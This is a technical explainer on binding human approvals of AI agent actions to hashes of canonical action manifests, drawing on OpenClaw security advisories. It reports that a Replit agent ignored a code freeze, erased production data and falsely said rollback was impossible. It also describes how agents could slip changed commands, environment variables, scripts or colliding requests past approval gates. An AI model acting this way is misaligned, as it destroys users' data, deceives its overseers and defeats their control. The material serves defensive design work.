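# Binding human approval to a cryptographic hash of a canonical action manifest

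## What does it mean to bind an approval to a hash?

Hash-bound approval is a safeguard for AI agents that ask a person's permission before they act. The system writes the proposed action as a structured record, computes a short fingerprint of that record with a cryptographic hash function, and stores the person's approval with the fingerprint. Just before the action runs, a component outside the agent's control computes the fingerprint again from what it is about to execute, and refuses to proceed if the two fingerprints differ. This prevents the agent from using approval for one action to carry out a different one.

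An AI agent is a language model that a program has connected to tools such as a command line, a mail account or a database. The model produces a tool call, a small structured message that names a tool and gives its arguments, and the surrounding program (the runtime) carries out the call. Many runtimes stop and show a person an approval prompt before a call with serious consequences. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time.

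UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, describes a July 2025 incident in which an agent on the coding platform Replit damaged a project of the company SaaStr, with no pause for human approval in place. The user had repeatedly told the agent to freeze the code. On the ninth day of the build, it ran a destructive migration (a change to a database's structure) against the production database and erased live records for about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible. The slides list human review of the exact migration before it ran as one of the missing controls.

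A prompt alone would have made someone look at the action, but it would not have stopped the action from changing before it ran. Suppose an agent asks to run `python3 migrate.py --table orders` in the folder `/srv/shop`, against a production database. The runtime saves the pending call. Ten minutes later, a developer reads the prompt and clicks "approve", and the runtime resumes the saved call. In those ten minutes, a compromised agent, another program that can write to the saved state, or a bug could have changed the arguments. The click records only yes or no, so it doesn't tie the approval to the `orders` table. When Kodathala and colleagues tested the agent frameworks LangGraph and Agno, both executed whatever arguments the saved state held when they resumed.

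### Hash functions and digests

A cryptographic hash function takes a sequence of bytes of practically any length and computes an output of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256, a US federal standard, gives 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same bytes always give the same digest. A tiny change to the bytes gives a digest with no visible relation to the first, as a full stop at the end of a well-known test sentence demonstrates:

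```
The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog
d7a8fbb307d7809469ca9abcb0082e4f8d5651e46d3cdb762d02d0bf37c9e592

The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog.
ef537f25c895bfa782526529a9b63d97aa631564d5d789c2b765448c8635fb6c
```

Different inputs with the same digest must exist, because there are far more possible inputs than the 2^256 possible digests. What matters is whether anyone can find them. Two properties describe this, with H for the hash function:

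- Second-preimage resistance: given an input m, nobody can feasibly find a different input m′ with H(m′) = H(m).
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs m and m′ with H(m) = H(m′).

The difference is who picks the first input. An attacker who must match a record that somebody else wrote can do little better than try candidates one by one, which takes about 2^256 attempts for SHA-256. An attacker who picks both inputs has an easier job, since each new candidate may match any of the earlier ones. A list of q candidates contains about q²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^−256, so a match becomes likely once q is near 2^128, which is still far more candidates than anyone can feasibly try.

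Agent approvals need collision resistance because the agent helps write its own requests. A hostile agent could prepare a harmless request and a harmful one, adjust both until their digests match, and submit the harmless one for approval. Second-preimage resistance would not prevent this. MD5 and SHA-1 are unsuitable because researchers have published collisions for both.

Anyone who has the manifest can compute its digest, including the agent, so knowing the digest doesn't show that a person approved the action. That evidence has to come from the approval record, which ties an identified approver to the digest.

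### From an action to bytes

The system hashes an action manifest, which is a structured description of everything that determines what the action will do. Its name varies between designs. The UT Austin slides use the term "intent", Kodathala and colleagues use "effect descriptor", and HARP, a proposed open protocol for human authorization of agent actions, uses "artifact". In all of them, a person approves an exact operation with its exact values. The UT Austin slides contrast an effect with a goal. An agent told to fix the grades and notify everyone works out the targets, values and recipients while it is running. A manifest for publishing a makeup quiz instead gives the course number, the quiz number, the student, the opening and closing times, and a hash of the questions.

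Hash functions work on bytes, and the same manifest can be written as many different byte sequences. JSON, the usual text format for such records, allows fields in any order and extra spaces between them. These variants mean the same thing but have different digests. Canonicalization removes the variation by converting them all to one agreed byte sequence. A common choice is the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS, RFC 8785), which, among other rules, sorts the fields and removes optional spaces. HARP defines its own similar profile and makes it a binding part of the protocol, because two programs whose output differs by one byte will compute different hashes for the same action.

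### The mechanism in five steps

**Build the manifest.** For the database migration, a short one could look like this:

```
{
  "target": "db-prod-01",
  "cwd": "/srv/shop",
  "argv": ["python3", "migrate.py", "--table", "orders"]
}
```

The field `argv` holds the list of separate strings that the program receives as arguments, `cwd` is the working directory, and `target` identifies the production database. A real record would need more, such as the content of `migrate.py`, but these three fields are enough to explain the mechanism. In both HARP and ASU (the reference system that Kodathala and colleagues built), the component that guards execution creates this record. The agent may attach an explanation in its own words, but ASU keeps that text out of the record.

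**Canonicalize and hash it.** Under JCS the manifest becomes a single line of 92 bytes, with the fields in alphabetical order. Call its SHA-256 digest D1. If the agent asks for the `customers` table instead, the line grows to 95 bytes and has another digest, D2, of the same length as D1. On a Linux machine these two commands print them:

```
# D1, the approved action
printf '%s' '{"argv":["python3","migrate.py","--table","orders"],"cwd":"/srv/shop","target":"db-prod-01"}' | sha256sum

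# D2, the same action with one argument changed
printf '%s' '{"argv":["python3","migrate.py","--table","customers"],"cwd":"/srv/shop","target":"db-prod-01"}' | sha256sum
```

The developer sees an approval card with the command, the folder and the database. Nobody can judge an action from a digest of 64 hexadecimal characters, so the card has to show readable content taken from the same manifest that the system hashed.

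**The system records the approval against the digest.** The record shows that a particular person approved D1. The sample code from UT Austin adds the approver's identity, the time of issue, an expiry 15 minutes later, and a nonce, a random value that the system accepts only once. Without the nonce, a valid approval of D1 could authorize the same migration twice. In HARP, the approver's own device signs the decision, so a program without the signing key cannot forge an approval.

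Before running an action, the enforcement point, the component that can run or refuse it, builds a manifest from the current call, hashes it, and checks whether that hash was approved. If the call still names `orders`, the hash is D1 and the enforcement point runs the migration. If the call names `customers`, the hash is D2, which has no approval, so the enforcement point refuses. In ASU, the gateway also keeps the approved descriptor and executes that stored copy, so the agent's second version never runs. If the agent resubmits arguments with a different digest, the gateway returns an error.

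Designs differ in where they record the time. The UT Austin code keeps it in the approval, outside the hashed intent, so the same command always has the same digest, and two approvals of it differ only in their nonce and expiry. Kodathala and colleagues also put issue and expiry times in the descriptor, so identical commands requested at different times have different digests. Either design can work, but the enforcement point must not put a new timestamp in the record before comparing digests, because that would make every valid approval fail.

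### What a matching digest proves

Let M be the manifest that the person approved, C the canonicalization function, and H the hash function. The approval stores d = H(C(M)). Later, the enforcement point builds a manifest M′ from the pending call and runs the call only if H(C(M′)) = d.

Concluding from matching digests that "this is the action the person approved" takes three inferences. The first is that C(M′) and C(M) are, for practical purposes, the same bytes, which follows from collision resistance. The second is that the two manifests mean the same thing, which holds only if canonicalization never maps manifests with different meanings to the same bytes. The third is that they describe the same action, which holds only if the manifest records everything that determines the action. Cryptography supports only the first inference. The other two depend on how carefully somebody designed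 the record and the code that fills it in.

A mistake in constructing the canonical manifest can produce a false match, in which two materially different actions yield the same digest and one approval covers both. It can also produce a false mismatch, in which the same action yields two digests and the system refuses a valid approval. A false mismatch causes delay and frustration, but a false match defeats the purpose of the check, and no error appears because the digests match.

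Even a perfect match does not show that the decision was a good one. A developer who reads an accurate card and approves a ruinous migration has still approved it, and Kodathala and colleagues say their system does not defend against that case.

### Approvals tied to something looser

Most people who have used a coding agent know a different kind of approval, one tied to a session, a tool or a call number. In the migration example, these approvals behave differently from an approval of D1.

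If a person approves the `orders` migration by approving the whole session, the agent can also run the `customers` migration and any other command until the session ends. An approval by tool name ("always allow Python") is just as broad and may last longer. The agent doesn't have to tamper with anything in either case, because the approval covers the later command even though the person had only `orders` in mind.

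An approval is narrower if it names a call identifier, such as `call_17`, that the runtime assigned to one pending request. But the identifier does not determine the call's arguments. If the runtime looks them up only when it resumes, and something has rewritten them in the meantime, the call could now target the `customers` table and the approval would still match. Runtimes differ here. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, the OpenAI Agents SDK tied each call identifier to one canonical set of arguments and rejected a resumed run whose arguments differed. Pydantic AI, another framework, executed the arguments in a message history that the caller supplied. A call identifier is therefore safe only when some other mechanism fixes what it refers to, while a digest needs no such mechanism because it is computed from the content.

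The looser forms remain in use because they interrupt people less often. Under strict binding, a developer with forty tables to migrate faces forty prompts, and people stop reading prompts when there are that many. One compromise is a limited standing permission. In ASU, the approver can sign a grant that names every argument, lets particular ones vary within a stated bound, and caps the number of uses and the lifetime. HARP also allows approvals that last for a fixed time or a session, but its rules forbid any of these from weakening the tie to the artifact's hash. A limited standing permission covers more than an approval of D1, but the approver can at least see how much more.

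### The same rule in European payments

EU payment law imposed this requirement before it was applied to AI agents. When someone in the EU pays online, the payment provider must generally apply strong customer authentication, which checks at least two of something the payer knows, something the payer has and something the payer is, and produces an authentication code. Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) also requires "dynamic linking". The payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, the code the provider accepts must correspond to both, and any change to either must invalidate the code. Under Article 4, the provider may accept a code only once.

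A payer who authenticates a €50 payment to a bookshop has therefore authorized only that amount to that payee. If malicious software changes the amount to €500 or swaps the payee, the code no longer works. This closely parallels the five steps, since the payer sees the content, the code is tied to that content, and the provider compares the payment with the code before executing it.

The regulation requires this result but does not prescribe a hash. In the recitals, the European Commission lists one-time passwords, digital signatures and other cryptographic assertions as examples of what a code may be based on. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the rules specify no technical solution for dynamic linking. The regulation is therefore a precedent for the principle of binding more than for the mechanism.

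This precedent also has an unusually easy manifest, because lawmakers could name the two things that matter in a payment, the amount and the payee. Even then, batches of payments needed their own rule. Article 5 ties the code for a batch to the total amount and the specified payees. Read literally, that rule doesn't fix how the total is divided among the payees, so the division could change without invalidating the code. A shell command has no comparable two-item list, and anything its manifest omits can change in the same way.

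The EU is replacing the law behind these rules but keeping dynamic linking. Article 85(8) of the compromise text of the new Payment Services Regulation (Council of the EU, 2026) requires authentication for remote payment orders to dynamically link the transaction to a specific amount and a specific payee. For payments made by holding a device near a terminal, where authentication needs the device's internet connection, Article 85(9) also permits harmonised security measures with identical effect. The rule that a change invalidates the code is currently in the 2018 technical standards (Regulation 2018/389), and the new regulation requires the EBA to draft new standards within a year of its entry into force. The law firm A&L Goodbody expects in its briefing *PSD3 and PSR* that these will replace the 2018 standards, so the exact wording of the invalidation rule may change.

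None of this was law as of 2 November 2026, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). The Council had adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, but Parliament's second reading, signature and publication were still to come. The 2018 text remains the reference until new standards apply.

### direnv and the changed file

A more everyday precedent is direnv, a command-line tool that loads a project's settings whenever the user enters its folder. The settings live in a file named `.envrc`, which can contain shell commands, so loading it automatically is dangerous. The direnv manual explains that, without a safeguard, any downloaded repository or unpacked archive could wipe the user's hard drive as soon as the user entered the folder. direnv therefore blocks a new `.envrc` until the user types `direnv allow`. The guide to devenv, a tool that works with direnv, reproduces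 the blocking message, which prompts the user to approve the file's content.

If someone edits an approved `.envrc`, direnv blocks it until the user approves it again. Trusting the folder or the author once is not enough. In this respect, direnv is stricter than an agent runtime that grants permission for a whole session.

direnv's approval covers the text of `.envrc`, but not necessarily the files it loads. A feature request on the project's issue tracker, *use flake should prompt user for re-approval if flake.nix changed*, concerns an `.envrc` whose only line is `use flake`. That line loads `flake.nix`, which holds the real configuration for the package manager Nix. The user who filed the request pointed out that direnv asked for approval again only if `.envrc` changed. If someone upstream rewrote `flake.nix`, the old approval would still apply. Among the functions on direnv's reference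 page, `source_up` loads another `.envrc` from a parent folder without checking it, while `source_url` fetches a script and verifies it against a hash that the user supplies.

The three-field manifest for the migration has the same weakness as the one-line `.envrc`. It fixes the command `python3 migrate.py --table orders` but not the contents of `migrate.py`. An agent can edit the script after the approval, run the approved command unchanged, and still get D1.

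## What must the manifest record about a command and its environment?

The command `python3 migrate.py --table orders` does not determine which copy of Python runs, which folder `migrate.py` comes from, which database the script connects to, or what the user account may do there.

Developers found such gaps one at a time in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw's central process, the gateway, either runs a command itself or forwards it through a call named `system.run` to a node, a second machine paired with the first. In 2026 the project published a series of security advisories about approvals that did not cover everything that affected the command.

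One of them, CVE-2026-32058, led OpenClaw to define what an approval must cover. The security company Corgea reproduces the advisory in *OpenClaw Node system.run approval context-binding weakness in approval-enabled host=node flows*. Up to version 2026.2.25, a caller who had an approval's identifier could in some setups reuse the approved request with different environment variables. The fix introduced a record, `systemRunBindingV1`, which covers the argument vector, working directory, agent, session, and a hash of the environment. OpenClaw now refuses to run the command if this record is missing or does not match. The developers rated the flaw medium because most single-user installations do not depend on this kind of approval.

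Those fields are most of what a command needs. A complete manifest also identifies the tool, the program and the user account.

### Tool and schema version

Suppose a file tool offers two operations, `archive` and `delete`, which both take a single `path`. If the manifest records only the path, one approval covers both operations. A tool's name can also be ambiguous. Many agents get their tools from several servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, and two servers may both offer a tool called `publish_page`. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, *Exec approvals*, a standing permission for an MCP tool therefore names the agent and the server as well as the tool, but it does not fix the arguments.

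The tool's version matters because an update can change what the same arguments do. If version 1 of a migration tool only simulates the change by default and version 2 applies it, `{"table": "orders"}` describes two different actions.

The manifest format needs a version too. A missing `env` field could mean "inherit everything" under one version and "start with nothing" under the next. The OpenClaw fix removed an older, unversioned way of matching approvals, so a caller can no longer fall back on its weaker rules.

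ASU, by Kodathala and colleagues, requires each tool to declare a closed schema, a complete list of the arguments it accepts and their types. The gateway denies a call that contains any other argument. Hashing an undeclared argument would fix its value, but the gateway could not interpret the argument and the approver would not know what it does. If a tool has no schema, ASU always requests approval and flags the missing schema on the card.

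### Program path

When a command gives a bare name such as `python3` rather than a path, the system searches the folders listed in the `PATH` variable, in order, and runs the first match. A different program can run if someone edits `PATH` or puts another file named `python3` in an earlier folder.

According to GitLab's *system.run approvals did not bind PATH-token executable identity, enabling post-approval executable rebind* (2026), an OpenClaw approval for a node once checked the command but did not pin the program that a bare name such as `tr` would run. On the gateway, OpenClaw now resolves each program before the review and checks it again before launch. It refuses to run the command if a new program of the same name appears earlier in `PATH`. For programs in writable locations, it also compares a hash of the file.

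The advanced page of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a narrower gap that remains on nodes. If the approved command starts a shell that starts other programs, the node identifies those inner programs only when the approved call arrives, so it does not detect a substitution made while the person was still deciding.

The manifest should record both the path that launches the program and the actual file it leads to, because the path is often a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. For example, a Python virtual environment may have its own `python3` that links to the system's copy, and Python uses the link's location to find the project's packages. If the enforcement point followed the link and launched the system's copy directly, the migration would run with different packages. If the manifest recorded only the link, someone could point the link at another program. OpenClaw's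 *Exec tool* describes the same approach, in which a command launches through its link and OpenClaw checks the file the link leads to.

### Argument vector

On Linux and macOS, a shell splits the line that a person types into the list of strings in `argv`, the argument vector. Joining the list back into text loses information:

```
["python3", "migrate.py", "--table", "orders", "archive"]
["python3", "migrate.py", "--table", "orders archive"]
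```

The JSON argument lists `["python3", "migrate.py", "--table", "orders", "archive"]` and `["python3", "migrate.py", "--table", "orders archive"]` both become `python3 migrate.py --table orders archive` when joined with spaces. The first names the table `orders` and passes `archive` as an extra argument, while the second names a single table, `orders archive`. Hashing the joined text gives both commands the same hash, but hashing the JSON lists gives them different ones.

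A shell may also replace parts of the text. In `--table $TABLE`, the table depends on the variable's value when the command runs, and a pattern such as `*.sql` depends on which files are in the folder. If an argument vector goes straight to the program, no shell makes these replacements, so `$TABLE` stays a literal string.

OpenClaw once identified an approval by a command's displayed text but executed the underlying argument list. GitLab's *system.run approval identity mismatch could execute a different binary than displayed* (2026) reports that the two could differ. OpenClaw's current allowlist, which determines which commands may run without a prompt, still uses both text and argument lists. For a rule written by hand, OpenClaw joins the arguments with single spaces and compares the result with a text pattern, but when the user clicks "Always allow", it stores a rule that matches the exact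 argument list.

On Windows, a new process receives its command line as one string and usually splits it into arguments itself, so the manifest should include the final string as well as the argument list that produced it.

A program can take instructions from standard input, the stream from which it reads text, as well as from its arguments. For example, the database client `psql`, started without a script, executes whatever SQL arrives on standard input. The manifest should therefore either state that this input is empty or identify its content.

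### Shells and other wrappers

A wrapper is a program whose job is to start another program. Two common ones are `sh -c`, which gives a piece of text to a shell, and `env`, which can set variables before it starts a command:

```
["sh", "-c", "python3 migrate.py --table $TABLE"]
["env", "PGHOST=db-prod-02", "python3", "migrate.py", "--table", "orders"]
```

The first line is formally an argument vector, but its third string is command text and has all the same problems. Hashing the vector fixes the characters in that string but not the table. In the second line, `PGHOST` sets the server that PostgreSQL clients use. The manifest's program field would contain `env`, and its environment field would omit `PGHOST`, even though the wrapper sets it. The hash still covers the variable because it appears in the vector, but a policy check that reads only the program and environment fields would miss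 it.

Unwrapping a command before hashing it is risky if the system then runs the original. Before version 2026.3.11, OpenClaw could show an approver only the text inside a shell wrapper while the node ran the complete outer command, according to *Node-host approvals could show misleading shell payloads instead of the executed argv* (2026) in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. OpenClaw now binds the exact argument vector that it executes and uses the inner text only as a preview. OSV's *OpenClaw has allowlist exec-guard bypass via env -S* (2026) describes a similar mismatch, in which the allowlist check classed a command as a plain call to `env` although it started a shell. The fix made the check match what actually runs.

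The safest rule is to refuse wrappers when a direct argument vector does the same job. The migration needs no shell, so `sh -c` adds only uncertainty. ASU represents shell commands as argument vectors and flags any interpreter that receives code on its command line, such as `python -c`.

OpenClaw is more permissive, and treats wrappers differently depending on how much it can establish about them. In its automatic mode, another language model reviews many commands in place of a person. OpenClaw instead sends `sh -c` and any `env` command that sets variables to a person for one-time approval, if its other checks pass. Login shells also go to a person, because they read startup files that the approval does not cover. That person has no better view of the startup files than the model would, so human review does not remove the risk.

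### Working directory

The manifest must record the working directory because `migrate.py` is a relative name. If the same argument vector runs in `/srv/shop-old`, Python loads a different script. Many programs also look for settings in the working directory, so even a command that gives full paths can behave differently elsewhere.

OpenClaw added the command's folder to different kinds of approval at different times. The February fix included it for individual approvals on nodes. The rules that "Always allow" creates have included it only since version 2026.8.1. When a user upgrades, OpenClaw deactivates the older rules, so the user has to approve those commands again.

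A manifest should hold the folder's resolved path, because a path may pass through a symbolic link and the same text can lead to a different folder later. The enforcement point should resolve the path again before launch. According to GCVE's *Node system.run approval bypass via parent-symlink cwd rebind* (2026), a record in a vulnerability database, OpenClaw approvals covered the visible path but not the location behind it. The fix makes the node prepare a fixed plan before approval, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25117* (2026) adds that the node rejects paths containing links that someone could change.

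### Environment variables

Every process has environment variables, named text values it normally inherits from the process that started it. They do not appear in the command, but programs use them to find code, settings and servers.

| Variable | What reads it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| `PATH` | Shells and other programs that start programs | Which file a bare program name refers to |
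| `LD_*` on Linux, `DYLD_*` on macOS | The system component that loads programs | Which library code runs inside a program |
| `PYTHONPATH` | Python | Where Python looks for imported modules |
| `GIT_CONFIG_*`, `GIT_SSH_COMMAND` | Git | Git's settings, and the program it uses for SSH connections |
| `NPM_CONFIG_*` | The JavaScript package manager npm | Settings such as the server that supplies packages |

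With the wrong `PYTHONPATH`, the approved migration could import a different database module. The program, arguments and folder would all match the manifest.

An OpenClaw request can include overrides, variables that the gateway or node adds to its existing environment. OpenClaw hashes these overrides and also blocks some outright. For commands on a real machine, it refuses any override of `PATH` or of the `LD_*` and `DYLD_*` families. OSV's *OpenClaw's system.run env override filtering allowed dangerous helper-command pivots* (2026), also known as GHSA-j425-whc4-4jgc, reports that up to version 2026.3.2, the review covered the program and its arguments, but some Git and npm overrides still reached the process. Version 2026.3.7 blocks those variables, including whole families that share a prefix.

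More gaps followed within weeks:

- OSV's *Code Execution via Missing Environment Variable Blocklist* (2026) concerns a Git template folder and the location of the AWS configuration file. Version 2026.3.28 fixed it.
- OSV's *Host exec environment overrides miss proxy, TLS, Docker, and Git TLS controls* (2026) covers settings for network connections and containers, which version 2026.3.31 blocks.
- The same version restricts the variables that choose a compiler, the subject of Rapid7's *CVE-2026-41373*.
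- On 9 April came both GitLab's *GIT_DIR and related git plumbing env vars missing from exec env denylist* (2026) and GitLab's *HGRCPATH, CARGO_BUILD_RUSTC_WRAPPER, RUSTC_WRAPPER, and MAKEFLAGS missing from exec env denylist* (2026), the second about build tools.

Nobody knows every environment variable that every program reads, so a blocklist can miss some, and a missing entry causes no error. A hash of all the overrides needs no such list, because changing any override changes the hash.

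A hash does not help if the agent's original request already contains a harmful override, because the approver then has to notice it. A command on an allowlist may run without an approver, so there is no approved digest to compare. OpenClaw therefore needs rules about permitted variables in addition to its hash.

### Three ways to handle the environment

The manifest can **bind every value** in the environment, including inherited variables. No value can then change unnoticed, but many mismatches will be false, because a normal environment contains values such as the terminal's width and the address of a temporary socket. If the developer approves the migration and the runtime restarts before running it, some of these will probably differ. A card with dozens of variables is also very hard to review.

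OpenClaw avoids most of this trouble by binding only the overrides. For scheduled jobs, a standing permission stops matching if the requested environment differs by even one byte. The comparison excludes inherited variables, and the March fix deliberately left them out because OpenClaw treats them as trusted. That is reasonable if the agent cannot alter the gateway's own environment, but if it can, for example by editing a startup file, the approval does not cover those changes.

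**The manifest can bind an allowed subset of environment variables.** The designers list the variables a command may have, the manifest records their values, and the enforcement point removes all others. OpenClaw applies a version of this to overrides for shell wrappers. After the flaw described in OSV's *OpenClaw has system.run shell-wrapper env injection via SHELLOPTS/PS4 can bypass allowlist intent* (2026), it cut the permitted overrides to `TERM`, `LANG`, the `LC_*` family and three settings for coloured output.

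An error in this list is less dangerous than an error in a blocklist. If the designers forget a variable that the migration needs, the migration fails and somebody investigates, whereas a variable missing from a blocklist can go unnoticed until someone abuses it. But the enforcement point must clear every variable that isn't listed. OSV's *Windows-compatible env override keys could bypass system.run approval binding* (2026) concerns variables that OpenClaw's binding omitted but its host still applied.

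The enforcement point can instead start the process with an **empty environment** and add exactly the variables in the manifest. Their values then come from the manifest, so the approver sees the whole environment and the enforcement point can reproduce it. Under the previous method, the permitted values come from the surrounding system and may vary between machines.

Starting with an empty environment has the drawback that someone must find out what each program needs. The environment also may not stay empty, since a login shell can read `/etc/profile` and set `PATH` again. OpenClaw describes this happening in its sandbox, an isolated container for running commands, and restores the requested `PATH` entries afterwards. If `HOME` is missing, Python can look up the user's home folder in the system's account database and load packages from that folder, unless an option such as `PYTHONNOUSERSITE`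 prevents it.

Starting from an empty environment suits the migration best, because the migration is one known script with few requirements and a wrong setting would have serious consequences. For a developer's everyday commands, an allowed subset of inherited variables is probably easier to work with. Binding every inherited value makes sense mainly where the environment is already small and stable, as in a container that the runtime builds new for each command.

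### Secrets

The migration needs a database password, and programs often receive passwords through environment variables. The password should not appear in the manifest, because the system copies the manifest's contents to approval cards and logs.

Replacing the password with its SHA-256 hash does not reliably hide it. Although nobody can reverse SHA-256, anyone who has the hash can hash guesses and compare the results. If the password is an eight-digit number, a computer that tries one million guesses per second can test all 10^8 possibilities in 100 seconds. Testing every possible value of a random 128-bit key would take the same computer about 10^25 years. The danger therefore depends on the secret's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is.

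The digest of the whole manifest has the same weakness. An attacker who knows every other field can insert each guess for the remaining field, hash the manifest and compare the result with the published digest. *The NOA Action Digest* (Toraman, 2026), an Internet-Draft submitted to the body that publishes internet standards, calls this "confirm-by-guess disclosure". It requires the digest's inputs to include a nonce with at least 128 random bits, so that nobody without the nonce can test guesses. The nonce must remain available to the enforcement point, which needs it to compute the same digest.

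*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), another Internet-Draft, permits salted hashes of sensitive values, provided the executing system can recompute them. A salt is a random value hashed together with the secret, which prevents an attacker from using a table of hashes prepared in advance. But if the manifest includes the salt along with the hash, anyone who reads the manifest can still test guesses against the hash. A weak password therefore needs a salt that stays secret, or a keyed hash.

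A keyed hash mixes in a secret key. With the common construction HMAC, a key k that only the enforcement point holds, and the canonicalization function C, the manifest could contain

t = HMAC(k, C(["PGPASSWORD", password])).

Someone who reads t cannot test password guesses without k. The enforcement point can recompute t from the password it is about to supply and detect whether the password has changed. If it replaces k between approval and launch, however, the values of t will differ even if the password is the same. Reusing k has a small drawback, because equal values of t reveal that two manifests used the same password.

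The alternative is to bind a reference, such as "version 7 of the secret `shop/db-migrator`". The enforcement point fetches the password from a secret store just before launch and adds it to the process. The manifest must include the version number, and the store must not let anyone overwrite an existing version. Otherwise, someone could replace the password with that of a more powerful account. Including the version means that a routine password change also requires a new approval, which is inconvenient but easy to explain.

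A reference is usually better for human approval because a person can recognize `shop/db-migrator` on a card but can't interpret an HMAC value. The HMAC is useful when no secret store exists or when the exact value matters.

OpenClaw has a feature, off by default, that keeps some secrets out of the process. The command receives a placeholder, and a proxy (a program that relays the command's network traffic) substitutes the real value in outgoing HTTPS requests. This suits web services, but an ordinary PostgreSQL connection does not use HTTPS, so the migration would still need its password.

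### User and privileges

The same command can fail harmlessly under one account and destroy data under another. Without a user field, approval to run a command under a read-only account would also cover running it as an administrator. The manifest should record the numeric user and group IDs that the operating system uses to check permissions, because an administrator can rename an account or give its name to someone else.

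The manifest should also record where the command runs. An OpenClaw request can specify `elevated` mode, which moves a command out of its sandbox and onto the real machine if the operator permits it. The request can also give the location as `auto`, which means the sandbox if one is active and otherwise, by default, the gateway's own machine. A manifest that copied `auto` would have the same digest in both cases, so it should record the location the runtime selected.

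OpenClaw's February binding has no field for the operating-system user. If the gateway or node always starts commands under its own account, that account is at least predictable. A runtime that can switch accounts or run some commands as an administrator needs the field.

### Agent and session

The manifest should also record the agent and session. They do not change what `migrate.py` does, but a person approves a request in a particular context. The developer may have approved the migration after watching a deployment agent make a backup. If a support agent in another conversation submits identical arguments a day later, the developer has not considered that request.

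Both OpenClaw's binding and the descriptor in ASU include the agent and the session. For scheduled jobs, OpenClaw also ties a standing permission to the job's definition. A substantive change to the job ends the permission, and restoring the old definition does not revive it. Pausing and restarting an unchanged job does not end the permission.

The agent and session could instead be stored in the approval record, as some designs do with the time. The digest would then identify only the command, which makes it easier to recognize the same command in different sessions. But the enforcement point would have to compare the agent and session separately, and if a developer forgot that check, another agent or session could use the approval. Including both values in the manifest is simpler to enforce, but the agent then needs a fresh approval whenever it retries in a new session.

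In either place, the runtime must supply the values, because an agent that could choose its own session identifier could copy the one from an approved request. Even correct values offer limited protection in OpenClaw, which treats everyone who can log in to a gateway as a trusted operator and does not present approvals as a barrier between users.

### The migration manifest

For the running example, the command part of the manifest could look like this:

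```
{
  "schema": "action-manifest/1",
  "tool": {"name": "exec", "version": "4.2.0"},
  "host": "app-01",
  "sandbox": false,
  "user": {"uid": 1042, "gid": 1042},
  "program": {
    "path": "/usr/bin/python3",
    "resolved": "/usr/bin/python3.12"
  },
  "argv": ["python3", "migrate.py", "--table", "orders"],
  "cwd": "/srv/shop",
  "stdin": null,
  "env": {
    "LANG": "C.UTF-8",
    "PATH": "/usr/bin:/bin",
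    "PGHOST": "db-prod-01",
    "PGUSER": "shop_migrator",
    "PGPASSWORD": {"secret": "shop/db-migrator", "version": "7"},
    "PYTHONNOUSERSITE": "1"
  },
  "agent": "deploy-agent",
  "session": "sess-0412"
}
```

The enforcement point starts with an empty environment and adds the six variables listed under `env`. It hashes the reference to the password and fetches the password only after the digests match. The value `null` for `stdin` means the script receives no input. Adding `PYTHONPATH`, moving to another folder or asking for a different account now changes the digest. The manifest still identifies `migrate.py` and the database only by name.

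## How should the manifest identify files and targets?

What a name such as `migrate.py` or `db-prod-01` refers to can change without changing the manifest's digest. Someone can save new code under the file name or direct the host name to another server.

How the manifest should identify a file or target depends on how the action uses it. If the action reads or runs a file, the manifest should record a digest of the file's contents, because they determine the outcome. A bank account or a live database changes constantly, so a digest of its contents would soon be out of date. The manifest should instead record a stable identifier that the issuer gives to one target and doesn't reuse.

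The manifest needs more than a stable identifier for anything the action will execute. In 2023, members of Tornado Cash, a privacy service on the Ethereum blockchain, approved a proposal identified by the address of its code. According to Composable Security's *Understanding the Tornado Cash Governance Attack*, an attacker replaced the code at that address between the vote and execution. OpenZeppelin (2023) also describes new code at the approved address. The replacement would have changed a digest of the code, even though the address stayed the same.

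### Which files to cover

OpenClaw had the same kind of gap with scripts. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), its approvals fixed a command's arguments but not the contents of the script those arguments named. A related advisory, OSV's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53*, describes how OpenClaw recorded no script contents and skipped the final check for script runners missing from a built-in list. Since version 2026.3.11, OpenClaw refuses to run an approved interpreter command unless it can tie the approval to exactly one local file.

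One file is not enough for the migration. Suppose `/srv/shop` contains these five:

```
/srv/shop
    db.py               functions that migrate.py imports
    migrate.py          the script
    settings.toml       configuration
    sql/
        customers.sql   changes to the customers table
        orders.sql      changes to the orders table
```

The script `migrate.py` reads `orders.sql` and sends its contents to the database. If someone changes a statement in `orders.sql` from adding a column to deleting the table, the digest of `migrate.py` stays the same, but the migration destroys the data. The manifest therefore has to cover imported code, configuration and data files as well as the script.

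Some of the code may be in generated files. Python keeps compiled copies of imported modules in a `__pycache__` folder, and it normally loads a copy if the modification time and size recorded in it match the source file's. A manifest that covers `db.py` but not this folder can miss the code that Python loads. Running the migration from a fresh copy of the project without `__pycache__` avoids the problem.

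### A Merkle tree of the project

A manifest could list every file with its digest. For a large project, a Merkle tree, in which one digest covers a whole folder, is more convenient. The system hashes each file, records each folder's entries and their digests, and then hashes those records.

Let H be SHA-256, and let a, b, c, d and e be the digests of `db.py`, `migrate.py`, `settings.toml`, `customers.sql` and `orders.sql`. The calculation starts with the innermost folder:

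```
S = H([["file", "customers.sql", d],
       ["file", "orders.sql",    e]])

R = H([["file", "db.py",         a],
       ["file", "migrate.py",    b],
       ["file", "settings.toml", c],
       ["dir",  "sql",           S]])
```

The manifest needs only R, the root digest. If someone changes one character in `orders.sql`, its digest e changes, and so do S and R. The other four file digests stay the same. To find the change, the system compares the old and new root records, where only the `sql` entry differs, and then compares the two records for that folder. It can skip any subfolder whose digest still matches, however many files it contains.

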